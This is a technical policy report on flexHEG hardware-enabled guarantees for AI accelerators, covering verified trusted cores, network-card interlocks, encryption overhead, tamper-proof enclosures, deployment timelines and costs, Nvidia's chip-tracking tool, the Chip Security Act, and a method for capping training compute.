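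Even so, the root would take up very little of the chip. Earl Grey's processor, Ibex, needs roughly 60,000 logic gates in its larger configurations. Earl Grey has two copies that check each other, which together need about half a million transistors at about four per gate. The working memory adds 6.3 million at six transistors per bit, and the ROM adds about a quarter of a million. Doubling the total to allow for cryptography gives some 14 million. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chip has 208 billion, so the root would account for less than 0.01 per cent of its transistors.

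### The gate

The gate can be smaller still. It needs only a latch, a countdown timer and some comparison logic. That is perhaps a few thousand logic gates, with no software and almost no computing power. Engineers can use automated tools to check every state such a circuit can reach. Making sure the accelerator cannot bypass the gate is harder, and depends on where the gate sits.

Petrie's embedded off-switch combines the gate with part of the root, because each of its thousands of circuits checks a licence independently. The total area grows with the number of circuits, but their logic only has to be verified once because the circuits are identical.

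### Rechecking one multiprocessor out of 192

The size of the policy engine depends on the policy. If the policy only counts clock cycles until a licence runs out, Earl Grey's processor is more than adequate. Petrie and Aarne favour a more demanding approach, in which the owner declares each operation the accelerator performs and the guarantee processor repeats some of them to check the results. They would like the guarantee processor to match the performance of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the repeated units that do a GPU's arithmetic) on a Blackwell chip, though they add that less could be workable.

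Nvidia's published rate for the B200, its Blackwell data-centre chip, is about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second. This excludes the doubling that Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros. One multiprocessor's share is then:

4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 192 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second

Earl Grey's processor runs at 100 megahertz and can complete at most one multiplication or addition per cycle, so it is too slow by a factor of about 230,000. For Earl Grey 2, which runs at about 150 megahertz, the factor is about 160,000. The real gaps would be larger, because neither processor has floating-point instructions and each would have to emulate them in software. OpenTitan's cryptographic accelerator works on 256 bits at a time, so it could process at most 32 8-bit numbers at once, which would still be too slow by a factor of several thousand.

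The divisor of 192 is doubtful because it is the number of multiprocessors on the full Blackwell die for graphics cards, while the B200 has 148 in use. Dividing by 148 gives 30 trillion operations a second instead of 23 trillion. Dividing the rate that Petrie and Aarne quote for the older H100 by 192 gives 10 trillion. The gap is very large with any of these figures.

The processors already inside Nvidia's GPUs fall between these extremes. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a summary of a talk by Nvidia's Frans Sijstermans, reports 10 to 40 of these processors per chip, all based on the open RISC-V instruction set. Petrie and Aarne cite the same talk when they suggest adapting them for governance. If a chip had 40, each completing two instructions per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz, together they would perform 120 billion operations a second, about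 a two-hundredth of what one streaming multiprocessor can do.

These cores also show why a designer has to count every component with control over the accelerator. They run more than 30 different control and management applications, and one of the cores, the GPU system processor, has full access to everything in the GPU. By Anderson's reasoning, its software would be part of the fixed core in any design where it could bypass the gate, even if another processor enforced the policy.

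The engine Petrie and Aarne want would therefore itself be a small AI accelerator, but it might be affordable. A 192nd of a B200 is about half a per cent of the chip, or roughly a billion transistors and 6 of its 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could typically accept a cost increase of 1–2%, though encrypting the links between chips could add more than that. Verification is the greater obstacle. They estimate that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and proving fewer than 10,000 lines of seL4 correct took about 20. The arithmetic units are repetitive, so one proof could cover many copies, but the firmware that interprets declarations, schedules checks and reads the accelerator's memory lacks that repetition.

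### Checking with less power

For some policies, far less computing power may be enough. Each entry in a matrix product combines one row with one column. If each has 16,384 numbers, recomputing an entry takes about 33,000 operations, so a processor doing 100 million operations a second can check about 3,000 entries a second. If the owner falsifies a fraction *f* of the entries and the processor checks *n* at random, its chance of catching at least one is:

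1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of entries are false, 459 checks have a 99% chance of detecting the falsification and would take the processor about 0.15 seconds. They would take about eight seconds if the processor had to emulate floating-point arithmetic in software at 50 instructions per operation. To hide a large training run this way, someone would have to falsify a substantial share of the results, so a microcontroller could probably catch it.

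This works only if the processor picks its entries after the accelerator has committed to its answers, and if it reads the true inputs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake memory readings that travel through several components. A policy of this kind is therefore likely to be limited more by access to trustworthy data than by arithmetic.

Sampling is much worse at catching rare violations. For instance, a single false step might break a rule about how a model was initialised. Even a processor that rechecks one operation in 192 would miss that step more than 99% of the time, and a microcontroller that rechecks one in 45 million would almost certainly miss it.

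Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a method in the 1970s that can check a whole matrix product by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector. For square matrices with *n* rows, one round takes about 6*n*² operations, compared with 2*n*³ for the original product. With 16,384 rows, the original product takes about 5,500 times as many operations as one round of checking. Checking everything a B200 does would then take about 0.8 trillion operations a second per round, far less than the 23 trillion needed to imitate one multiprocessor. Each round has at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong product, so the check would need a few rounds, and rounding errors would complicate the comparison. The processor would also have to read every matrix in full, so memory access is again the main difficulty.

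### Policies that need judgement

Policies that require judgement could need a much larger engine. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues notes that in an ambitious version, the rule-checking logic might be a large AI model. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to process one token (a word or part of a word). Earl Grey's processor would take at least 160 seconds per token. Even at one byte per parameter, the model's weights would need about 60,000 times as much working memory as Earl Grey has.

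The interim report suggests running such a model on the accelerator and having the secure processor recheck random parts of the calculation. These checks could confirm that the accelerator ran the approved model, but not that the model judged the workload correctly. A proof needs an exact statement of the right answer, which a policy that relies on an AI model's judgement probably lacks.

An engine that does little arithmetic can also become too large to verify. The Intel Management Engine, a separate processor built into Intel's PC chipsets, began in the 2000s largely as a way for companies to manage computers remotely. By 2015 it was x86-based, ran a version of the MINIX operating system, and had added other functions such as copy protection. Its firmware ranged from about 1.5 megabytes to several megabytes, compared with tens of kilobytes for OpenTitan's boot code. In 2017 Mark Ermolov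 and Maxim Goryachy of the security firm Positive Technologies ran unsigned code on it using a buffer overflow, a bug that lets oversized input overwrite other data. The flaw was in firmware that Intel had signed, so a correct signature check could not have stopped them.

The estimates below are rough, and the transistor counts are inferences from published designs.

| Part | Code | Circuits | Operations a second | Prospect of a complete proof |
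|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 32 to 192 KiB of ROM | About 14 million transistors | 10<sup>8</sup> | Good for the code at the lower end |
| Gate | None | A few thousand logic gates | Negligible | Good |
| Engine that meters licences | Probably tens of kilobytes | Similar to the root | 10<sup>8</sup> | Good |
| Engine that matches one multiprocessor | No published estimate | About a billion transistors | 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Doubtful for the whole engine |
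| Engine that uses an AI model | About 8 gigabytes of weights | Probably the accelerator itself | Depends on the model | None for the model's judgement |

### If the policy engine is flawed

Even if the root works perfectly, it can start correctly signed firmware that contains a bug like Intel's. The owner could then send the policy engine a malformed declaration, take control of the engine and open the gate, which would let them ignore the policy on that chip. The design would fail Anderson's standard because the root plays no part in decisions after start-up.

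Even after a successful attack on the firmware, the owner can't copy or change the device secret, the version counter or the approver list if the hardware keeps firmware away from them. The root would reject altered firmware at the next restart, so the owner would have to repeat the attack after every restart. On a chip whose attestation keys depend on the firmware, as OpenTitan's do, a captured engine could issue false statements about its computations, but it could not make them appear to come from a newer firmware version. Anyone who learned of the bug could disregard all statements from the flawed version.

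The root also makes the failure repairable, because it accepts a corrected version that the approvers have signed. Intel fixed its 2017 flaw with a firmware update, but an attacker who could write to the computer's flash memory could restore the old version. A version counter is meant to prevent this.

Repair works only if the captured engine cannot block it. Firmware looks like a safe place for an expiry rule as long as the owner can't alter signed code. But an owner who exploits a bug can make the running firmware ignore the expiry date and never restart. For protection against this attack, the deadline has to be in the fixed core. One way to do this would be:

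1. The gate has a timer that only the root can reset. When the timer runs out, the gate closes and the guarantee processor restarts.
2. The root issues a fresh random number and waits for a signed licence that contains this number and a minimum firmware version.
3. If the licence is valid and the firmware is recent enough, the root resets the timer and starts the firmware.

The root has to check the licence itself, because otherwise the owner could restart the flawed version and exploit it again. This adds little code, since the root already checks signatures and compares version numbers. The restarts interrupt work, but large training runs already cope with interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 GPUs, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Restarting all the chips at once every week would have added about eight.

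The licence interval also limits the damage a bug can do after the approvers release a fix. At 40% of their 8-bit rate, 10,000 B200s perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a week and 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 90 days. Petrie and Aarne use 10<sup>26</sup> as an example of a limit on one workload. After a fix was released, an owner of this cluster could still exceed that limit if licences lasted 90 days, but not if they lasted a week. No interval helps against a bug that the approvers haven't discovered, because they would keep renewing licences for the flawed version.

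Designers can also reduce how much of the engine has to be correct. Nvidia's internal processors use a separation kernel, which divides software into independent partitions that engineers can verify separately, and seL4 could do a similar job. The code that reads the owner's declarations could run in one partition, and a much smaller program with sole control of the gate could run in another. An owner who took control of the first partition could send false verdicts but could not operate the gate directly. This helps little if the smaller program accepts every verdict, but helps more if it also enforces a simple limit of its own, such as a maximum number of clock cycles per licence.

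A baseline ruleset that the root must always accept can't be repaired in this way, so its code counts towards the size of the fixed core. A cap on how many chips may work together needs code for exchanging keys and managing encrypted links, which could easily make the baseline larger than the root. A baseline that only slowed the accelerator to a set fraction of its normal speed could be built into the gate without any software.

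## Placing the core on the accelerator and protecting it from tampering

Whether an accelerator can bypass its gate depends on where the designer puts the gate and how easily the owner can reach it with tools. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding flexHEG functions to an accelerator: new circuits in the accelerator, a separate device attached later, new firmware for processors already on the board, and software on the server that manages the accelerator. Options later in this list are generally faster to deploy but give weaker protection.

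### Four ways to add the core

Integrated hardware gives the designer the most freedom. The guarantee processor becomes part of the accelerator's main chip or its circuit board, and the boot code, gate and one-way state can all be permanent. On the main chip, the same mask (the pattern used to print circuits) produces both the processor and the accelerator, so nobody can divert chips before the core goes in. The processor can monitor memory, instructions or anything else the designer wires to it, and signals inside a chip are much harder to alter than signals that cross a board. But only the accelerator's designer can integrate the processor, and they must repeat the work for each type of accelerator. Outsiders would also struggle to audit circuits spread throughout a proprietary chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate block whose design the manufacturer could publish, though this gives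 up some of the protection of spreading the circuits out.

A retrofitted device contains its own fixed core, but the accelerator's circuits are unchanged and would work just as well without it. The device therefore has to be tied to the accelerator, either by an enclosure around both or by being the only source of something the accelerator needs, such as a network connection. What the device can observe depends on how it connects. One existing prototype measures power use from outside. A card in a spare PCIe slot (the standard link between a server's components) could read the accelerator's memory, because Nvidia supports direct reads by other firms' devices. However, in April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which shields work on a GPU from the rest of the server, blocked such reads. A third party can build the device with little help from the accelerator's designer, but a data-centre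 operator has to accept it, and chips diverted before the device is installed never get a core.

Firmware relies on whatever fixed core the manufacturer has already built, usually a signature check and a version counter. An outside body can't make anything else permanent. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature, so a rule requiring k of n approvers would itself be firmware, and the manufacturer could remove it in the next release. However, firmware can observe the chip's internal activity very well, and Petrie and Aarne report that engineers appear to have formally verified the security logic on Nvidia's small internal processors. New firmware for a component needs a signature from the company that made it. Several companies supply parts for each accelerator board, so one of them could help even if the accelerator's designer refused.

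A software-only option needs no new hardware. It runs on the server's CPU in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the processor signs a record of the software it has loaded. The only permanent parts are the processor's security circuits and keys. An auditor with full logs can use the signatures to confirm which code and data went into a training run. But the owner can always run different software that keeps no such record, so this option can verify what a chip did but can't enforce anything. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* describes an open-source demonstration of controlled AI use based on Intel's version of these environments. The demonstration would need better performance and protection against certain hardware attacks before anyone could deploy it. According to an essay from the Institute for Progress, zero-knowledge proofs,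 which establish a claim about a computation using only cryptography, so far require far too much computation for AI workloads.

Firmware and software are more useful together. Firmware could stop the chip unless it received a licence at regular intervals, and a regulator could issue each licence only after seeing signed records for the previous period. Petrie and Aarne note that this would support guarantees about future use without any change to the hardware. However, the manufacturer would still control the key, and protection against physical attack would still be limited.

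| Option | What is fixed | What it can observe | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Everything the designer chooses to fix | Anything the designer connects | Accelerator designer |
| Retrofitted hardware | The added device only | Power, network traffic, memory through PCIe | Data-centre operator, perhaps a component maker |
| Firmware | The existing signature check and version counter | Potentially the whole chip | The company that signs the component's firmware |
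| Software | Existing security circuits and keys | Code and data that the owner runs in the protected mode | The owner and an auditor |

The entries on what is fixed are mostly inferred, because Petrie and Aarne compare the options by security, speed and access to data but do not list which parts are permanent.

A designer who chooses retrofitting or firmware must also choose a component. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the accelerator's main chip, would be an attractive site because it holds the model's weights and every leading accelerator needs it. Memory makers are working on adding processors to it, but in 2025 it had little or no programmable computing ability. The server's management module is much easier to replace and already measures power, but it sits away from the main data path, so an attacker might more easily feed it false readings. The network interface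 controller, or network card, is on the main data path.

### How an interlock works

Each accelerator in a large training run mostly multiplies matrices, and its work looks much the same whatever the run is for. Applying rules about the whole run therefore requires information about how data moves between accelerators. An interlock provides this information because it sits on the only route into and out of the accelerator. The guarantee processor reads the traffic there without relying on the accelerator's own reports of its activity.

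Suppose an owner wants to train a model on a thousand such devices. Combining the connection protocol of Petrie and Aarne with the checks they propose, the process would go like this:

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which, using each device's unique identity.
2. Each guarantee processor picks out the devices it will send to and obtains their public keys. It can request them from an outside authority, which may also set a limit on bandwidth or time, or look them up in a table stored on the device.
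3. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
4. It encrypts this session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
5. Each recipient decrypts the session key, can check that the sender has approval, and loads the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.
6. During training, outgoing data passes through a buffer and the interlock encrypts it. The guarantee processor reads a small fraction of the buffer and compares it with the operations the owner declared.
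7. If the two disagree, the guarantee processor refuses to certify the run. A device that enforces rules can also block the traffic.

A device without the right session keys can't take part, so the keys alone can cap the size of a cluster. The choice in the second step affects privacy. If devices have to ask an authority, it learns the layout of every cluster before the work starts. That might help an international agreement, but it conflicts with Dalrymple's wish for a device that works offline and reports to nobody. If devices use a local table, the authority learns nothing. For use between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of keys, so that others can compare the tables.

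Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. However, an attacker who compromises one device could use its keys to read or forge traffic from every device that sends to it. Senders can limit forgery by occasionally using their own private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent. Some network switches add up the results passing through them, which they can't do with encrypted data. Those switches would have to become flexHEG devices too, each with its own fixed core and enclosure.

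The interlock could be a block on the main chip, a small chip beside it, part of the memory, or a relay on the network. The closer it is to the main chip, the more data it has to handle. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby GPUs over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, which leads to the wider network.

### Building the interlock from a network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for third parties to modify. It handles traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory directly. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits that can process up to 100 gigabytes a second. Amazon already uses its own network cards in place of the standard ones in its NVL72 systems, which are Nvidia racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Amazon's Nitro cards keep different customers' virtual machines apart,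 which shows that a network card can serve as a security boundary.

The full plan requires more than today's cards provide. The card would need secure boot with rollback protection, a processor that third parties can audit, a random number generator, and enough protected storage for months of logs. The largest cloud companies also have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters, which would be expensive to replace.

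A more basic problem is that some traffic never reaches the network card. In an NVL72, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs through separate switches, so a card-based interlock can't monitor how the GPUs in a rack work together unless it reads their memory, and the owner might be able to fake those readings. This may be tolerable for a limit on very large training runs, because one rack running at 40% of the B200's 8-bit rate would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days and need about 24 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. But under a rule about smaller runs, or about what a trained model may do, the interlock could miss the entire workload.

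Each rack also has a network for storage and the internet, and another for management. Putting interlocks only on the main network between racks would leave these two open. They are probably slower, but an owner could still use them to move saved weights from one rack to another, so every exit from the rack needs an interlock or a physical block.

A card is also a weak gate because it can cut an accelerator off from other racks but can't stop it from computing on data it already has. A stronger gate would require accelerator firmware that stops the chip unless the card regularly sends a signed permission. The accelerator's manufacturer would have to sign that firmware, so the design would lose some of the independence that makes retrofitting attractive.

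### The cost of encryption

An interlock has to encrypt data at full speed. Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals any alteration. With a 256-bit key, AES applies 14 rounds of about four operations each to every byte, which they round to 50 operations. The check for alterations adds about half as much again, for a total of 75 operations a byte. The share of the accelerator's computing power is then:

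bandwidth × 75 ÷ 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>

The divisor is the number of 8-bit integer operations an H100 can perform each second.

| Traffic | Bytes a second | Operations a second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 9.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 6.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3,000 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 11.4% |

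These match the published results of about 0.5%, 3% and 11%. However, the printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11%. The stated answer of 0.5% fits the 128 gigabytes a second given for PCIe elsewhere.

The percentages are a rough guide to computing power, energy and board space. They assume that each encryption operation uses as much of these resources as one of the accelerator's ordinary arithmetic operations, though dedicated circuits could use less. Using the unrounded 56 operations for AES would raise each figure by about an eighth. Delay should matter less than the volume of data, because AES-GCM produces a stream of key material that doesn't depend on the data. Hardware can prepare this stream in advance and combine it with the data almost instantly. An interlock too slow to encrypt everything could instead check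 the authenticity of a random fraction of the traffic, though the rest would have no protection against eavesdroppers.

This cost depends on the size of the secure enclosure, because traffic that stays inside doesn't need encryption. An enclosure around a whole rack leaves only network traffic to encrypt, which costs about 0.5%. If each accelerator and its memory have their own enclosure, NVLink traffic also needs encryption and the total rises to about 4%. If the enclosure covers only the main chip, memory traffic brings the total to about 15%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political backing. By that standard, a rack-sized enclosure could suit voluntary use, an enclosure for each accelerator would need regulation, and one around only the main chip would need strong political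 support. The enclosures and guarantee processors would add to these costs.

### What an enclosure guarantees

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened or altered it. It can be as simple as seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear materials, and it probably doesn't need a battery. Some seals are imperfect, so tampering with a single enclosure might go unnoticed, but an owner would struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre without leaving a trace.

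For example, an owner would need about 7,100 B200s, again at 40% of their 8-bit rate, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If the owner had 100,000 chips and tampered with 7,100 of them, a random inspection of 63 would have a 99% chance of including at least one tampered chip. If inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, they would need to examine about 130. These samples are small enough that even mediocre seals would be useful. But inspectors need access to the chips and a complete list of them, and they may discover a violation only after the training run has finished.

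A tamper-responsive enclosure acts by itself. Sensors monitor, for example, the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the walls, or the way radio waves reflect inside. Several independent sensors can each trigger the response, so the design has no single point of failure. What the response has to do depends on the promise it protects:

- To protect confidential data, it erases the data and the secret keys. The owner or an inspector also has to find out, so that nobody goes on using a compromised device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any device that falls silent.
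- To protect a rule about future use, it has to disable the accelerator permanently before the attack succeeds.

How the designer adds the core limits the ways the tamper response can disable the accelerator. Large capacitors could be added to an existing design to send a damaging voltage through important components. Only the chip's designer can add antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, and could scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip. Nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat when ignited, is more experimental.

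The sensors also need power whenever the device is disconnected, including on its way from the factory. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests using batteries, or supplying power during transport as refrigerated shipping does. If losing power triggers the destruction, a flat battery would leave the owner without a working accelerator.

A third type of enclosure uses a physically unclonable function to derive a secret key from small physical irregularities in the enclosure's wall. Damage to the wall changes these irregularities, so the device can no longer recreate the key it needs to sign attestations and decrypt its data. This design needs no battery, but deriving a key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator can't work without, such as its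 firmware.

### Heat, repairs and enclosure size

Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic processors in this way for decades, but a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to leave the enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one that surrounds both has to let coolant through.

Liquid cooling makes the second arrangement easier. If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres of water or 6,000 litres of air per minute, so air-cooled enclosures need large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these openings with metallised foam that blocks any straight line of sight, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or a sealed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop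 at the wall.

Repairs are a harder problem because, for security, nobody should open an enclosure after the factory seals it. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Applying that share to all 466 gives at most about 360 hardware faults, or one per GPU every six or seven years. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have up to 11 faults a year. The number of repairs would be lower, because many faults need only a restart and some occur in cables or switches.

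| Enclosure around | Traffic to encrypt | Share of computing power | Hardware faults a year, at most | Enclosures containing 7,100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip only | Memory, NVLink, PCIe | 15% | 0.15 | 7,100 |
| One accelerator and its memory | NVLink, PCIe | 4% | 0.15 | 7,100 |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | Network traffic | 0.5% | 11 | About 100 |

The table combines H100 encryption overhead with Llama 3 failure rates, so its figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A rack-sized enclosure adds little encryption overhead and is quick to design, since it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But an attacker who opens one gains access to 72 accelerators, and its larger surface leaves more room for flaws. It would also need spare accelerators to keep working after several had failed. Spares suit the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches,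 better than Google's accelerators, which pass data to their neighbours in a grid and have to route around a failed chip.

Enclosing each accelerator separately seems the best compromise for a device that enforces rules, if its buyers can accept the 4%. For verification, a sealed rack with supervised repairs may be good enough, because inspectors can be present when someone opens it. The two can also be combined, so that a simple seal around the rack makes it harder to bring tools near the stronger enclosures inside.

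### Why states could probably defeat current enclosures

In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues wanted flexHEG devices to resist tampering even by states, but were unsure how much security was achievable. A year later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states could probably compromise the best enclosures then available.

Their evidence is indirect. When they wrote, only four devices held the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. All four came from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. But neither company publishes much about its defences, since hardware security still relies heavily on keeping designs secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell a strong enclosure from one that no capable attacker has yet tried to open. An open-source flexHEG device would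 have to be secure against people who had studied its plans.

States also have resources that companies don't. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a covert attack, and perhaps thousands if a government openly abandoned a treaty. A state might also help design the devices that are supposed to constrain it, and could use that role to introduce subtle weaknesses.

The cost of defeating each additional device matters more than whether a state can defeat one, but Petrie and Aarne say this cost is difficult to estimate. Defeating 7,100 enclosures at $1 million each would cost $7.1 billion, which might deter most governments. At $10,000 each, it would cost $71 million, a small sum next to the price of the chips. If an attack needs slow, skilled work on every device, the system could therefore remain useful even after the first device is defeated. It would not remain useful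 if the attack revealed a secret shared by all the devices, which is a good reason to give each device its own keys.

Intelligence agencies and inspectors may notice a large tampering operation, which also constrains an owner who wants to avoid being caught, but not a government that has openly broken an agreement. If the owner is a major state, current enclosures are therefore probably adequate only for verification.

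### How long it would take and what it would cost

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware starts when the accelerator manufacturer begins active work. The design time of one to four years is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. The 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace older ones come from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, the chips in use when a new generation appeared would make up about a tenth of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, reaching a tenth would take about five and a half years.

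A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would thus complete the change between August 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think deployment through added devices or a firmware update could take two to four years if integration with current hardware is straightforward. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the accelerator designers.

They also outline a programme that a third party could run for $10–100 million, with a tamper-evident enclosure and an interlock built from a network card:

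| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Review of existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Language and checks for declaring workloads | About 20 |
| Tools to translate accelerator code into that language | About 4 |
| Automated checks of basic guarantees | 4 |
| More sophisticated guarantees | 10 or more |

The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. A budget of $10 million would allow only about $110,000 to $190,000 per person-year, including equipment and test chips, so the lower end of the range looks optimistic. The programme gives tamper-responsive enclosures a lower priority because companies will probably develop them anyway to protect their model weights. The result would therefore support verification well before enforcement.

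### What exists in December 2026

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated its components between 2 and 6 on the standard nine-point technology readiness scale and set a target of at least 7 for all of them, the level of a working prototype in realistic conditions. The 2025 technical report set a target of deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030.

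In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. The power-measuring prototype shows that an added device can collect evidence from outside an accelerator. Neither is a tested combination of guarantee processor, interlock and secure enclosure on a leading data-centre accelerator.

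Philanthropists have funded work on more of the parts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Amodo Design was to receive $1.23 million, Earendil $1.34 million for two projects on security layers and standards, TamperSec $461,000, and university groups about $1 million. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled governors* records another $500,000 to Saturn Data in 2024 for prototypes. Together these grants total less than half of the $10 million at the low end of the proposed budget.

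Nvidia uses software instead, for a narrower purpose. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their GPUs across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and message delays to infer whether chips are where they should be.

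Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, estimates such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Fleet Intelligence adds no fixed core to the chip, and a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. It matters to flexHEG mainly because Nvidia is now willing to require some customers to accept monitoring as a condition of business.

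The 2027 target looks unachievable for a full flexHEG device. By the most optimistic design estimate, a manufacturer starting now would have its first integrated chips in December 2027 at the earliest. A retrofitted device would take until at least late 2028. Only firmware and software could reach many accelerators by the end of 2027.

### The Chip Security Act

The US legislation most likely to affect chip hardware soon is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent smuggling of advanced chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 does not require changes to the chips. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that even periodic on-site audits would satisfy it, and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options.

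The timetable also favours simpler methods. Commerce would have one year to require a mechanism on exported chips, using techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act became law. A permanent circuit that takes one to four years to add would probably not qualify. In June, Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, drafted an amendment for the House defence bill that leaves more room for such a circuit. It would have Commerce assess possible chip security mechanisms and develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt them.

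In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called even the modest version's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's technical staff told him privately that they could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence about whether Nvidia could build a flexHEG device, because tracking a chip's location is much easier than verifying its computations.

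The act now depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate version of the bill would include the act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the bill. As of 4 December, the final text was unpublished and the bill was not yet law. If the chip provisions resemble the March version, software such as Fleet Intelligence might be enough to comply, and manufacturers would have little legal reason to start the slower work on a fixed core.

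## Writing a policy for the updatable layer: a limit on training compute

A policy could have a single rule: no training run may use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A US executive order required developers to report runs above this size from October 2023 until January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The number of operations is a rough proxy for what the finished model can do.

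The hard part is deciding which operations belong to a run. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre serves users and 20% trains models, when all of it is working on one training run. A developer could also present the stages of one long run as unrelated runs. Their method therefore ignores the developer's labels. For each piece of data, it counts every operation on any accelerator that could have influenced that data, and the cap applies to the total.

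### Counting in four steps

The interlock, through which all of an accelerator's data passes, keeps a list of sources. A source is normally one accelerator during one session of work. The method has four steps:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off, waits until its memory has lost any stored data, and switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identity and sets that session's count to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
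3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire list in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock reads the list and adds any sources it lacks. Where both lists include the same source, it keeps the higher count.

The guarantee processor adds up the list to find how much computation went into the accelerator's current data. To enforce the cap, it blocks any operation that would take the sum past 10<sup>26</sup>, including one that merges two earlier results.

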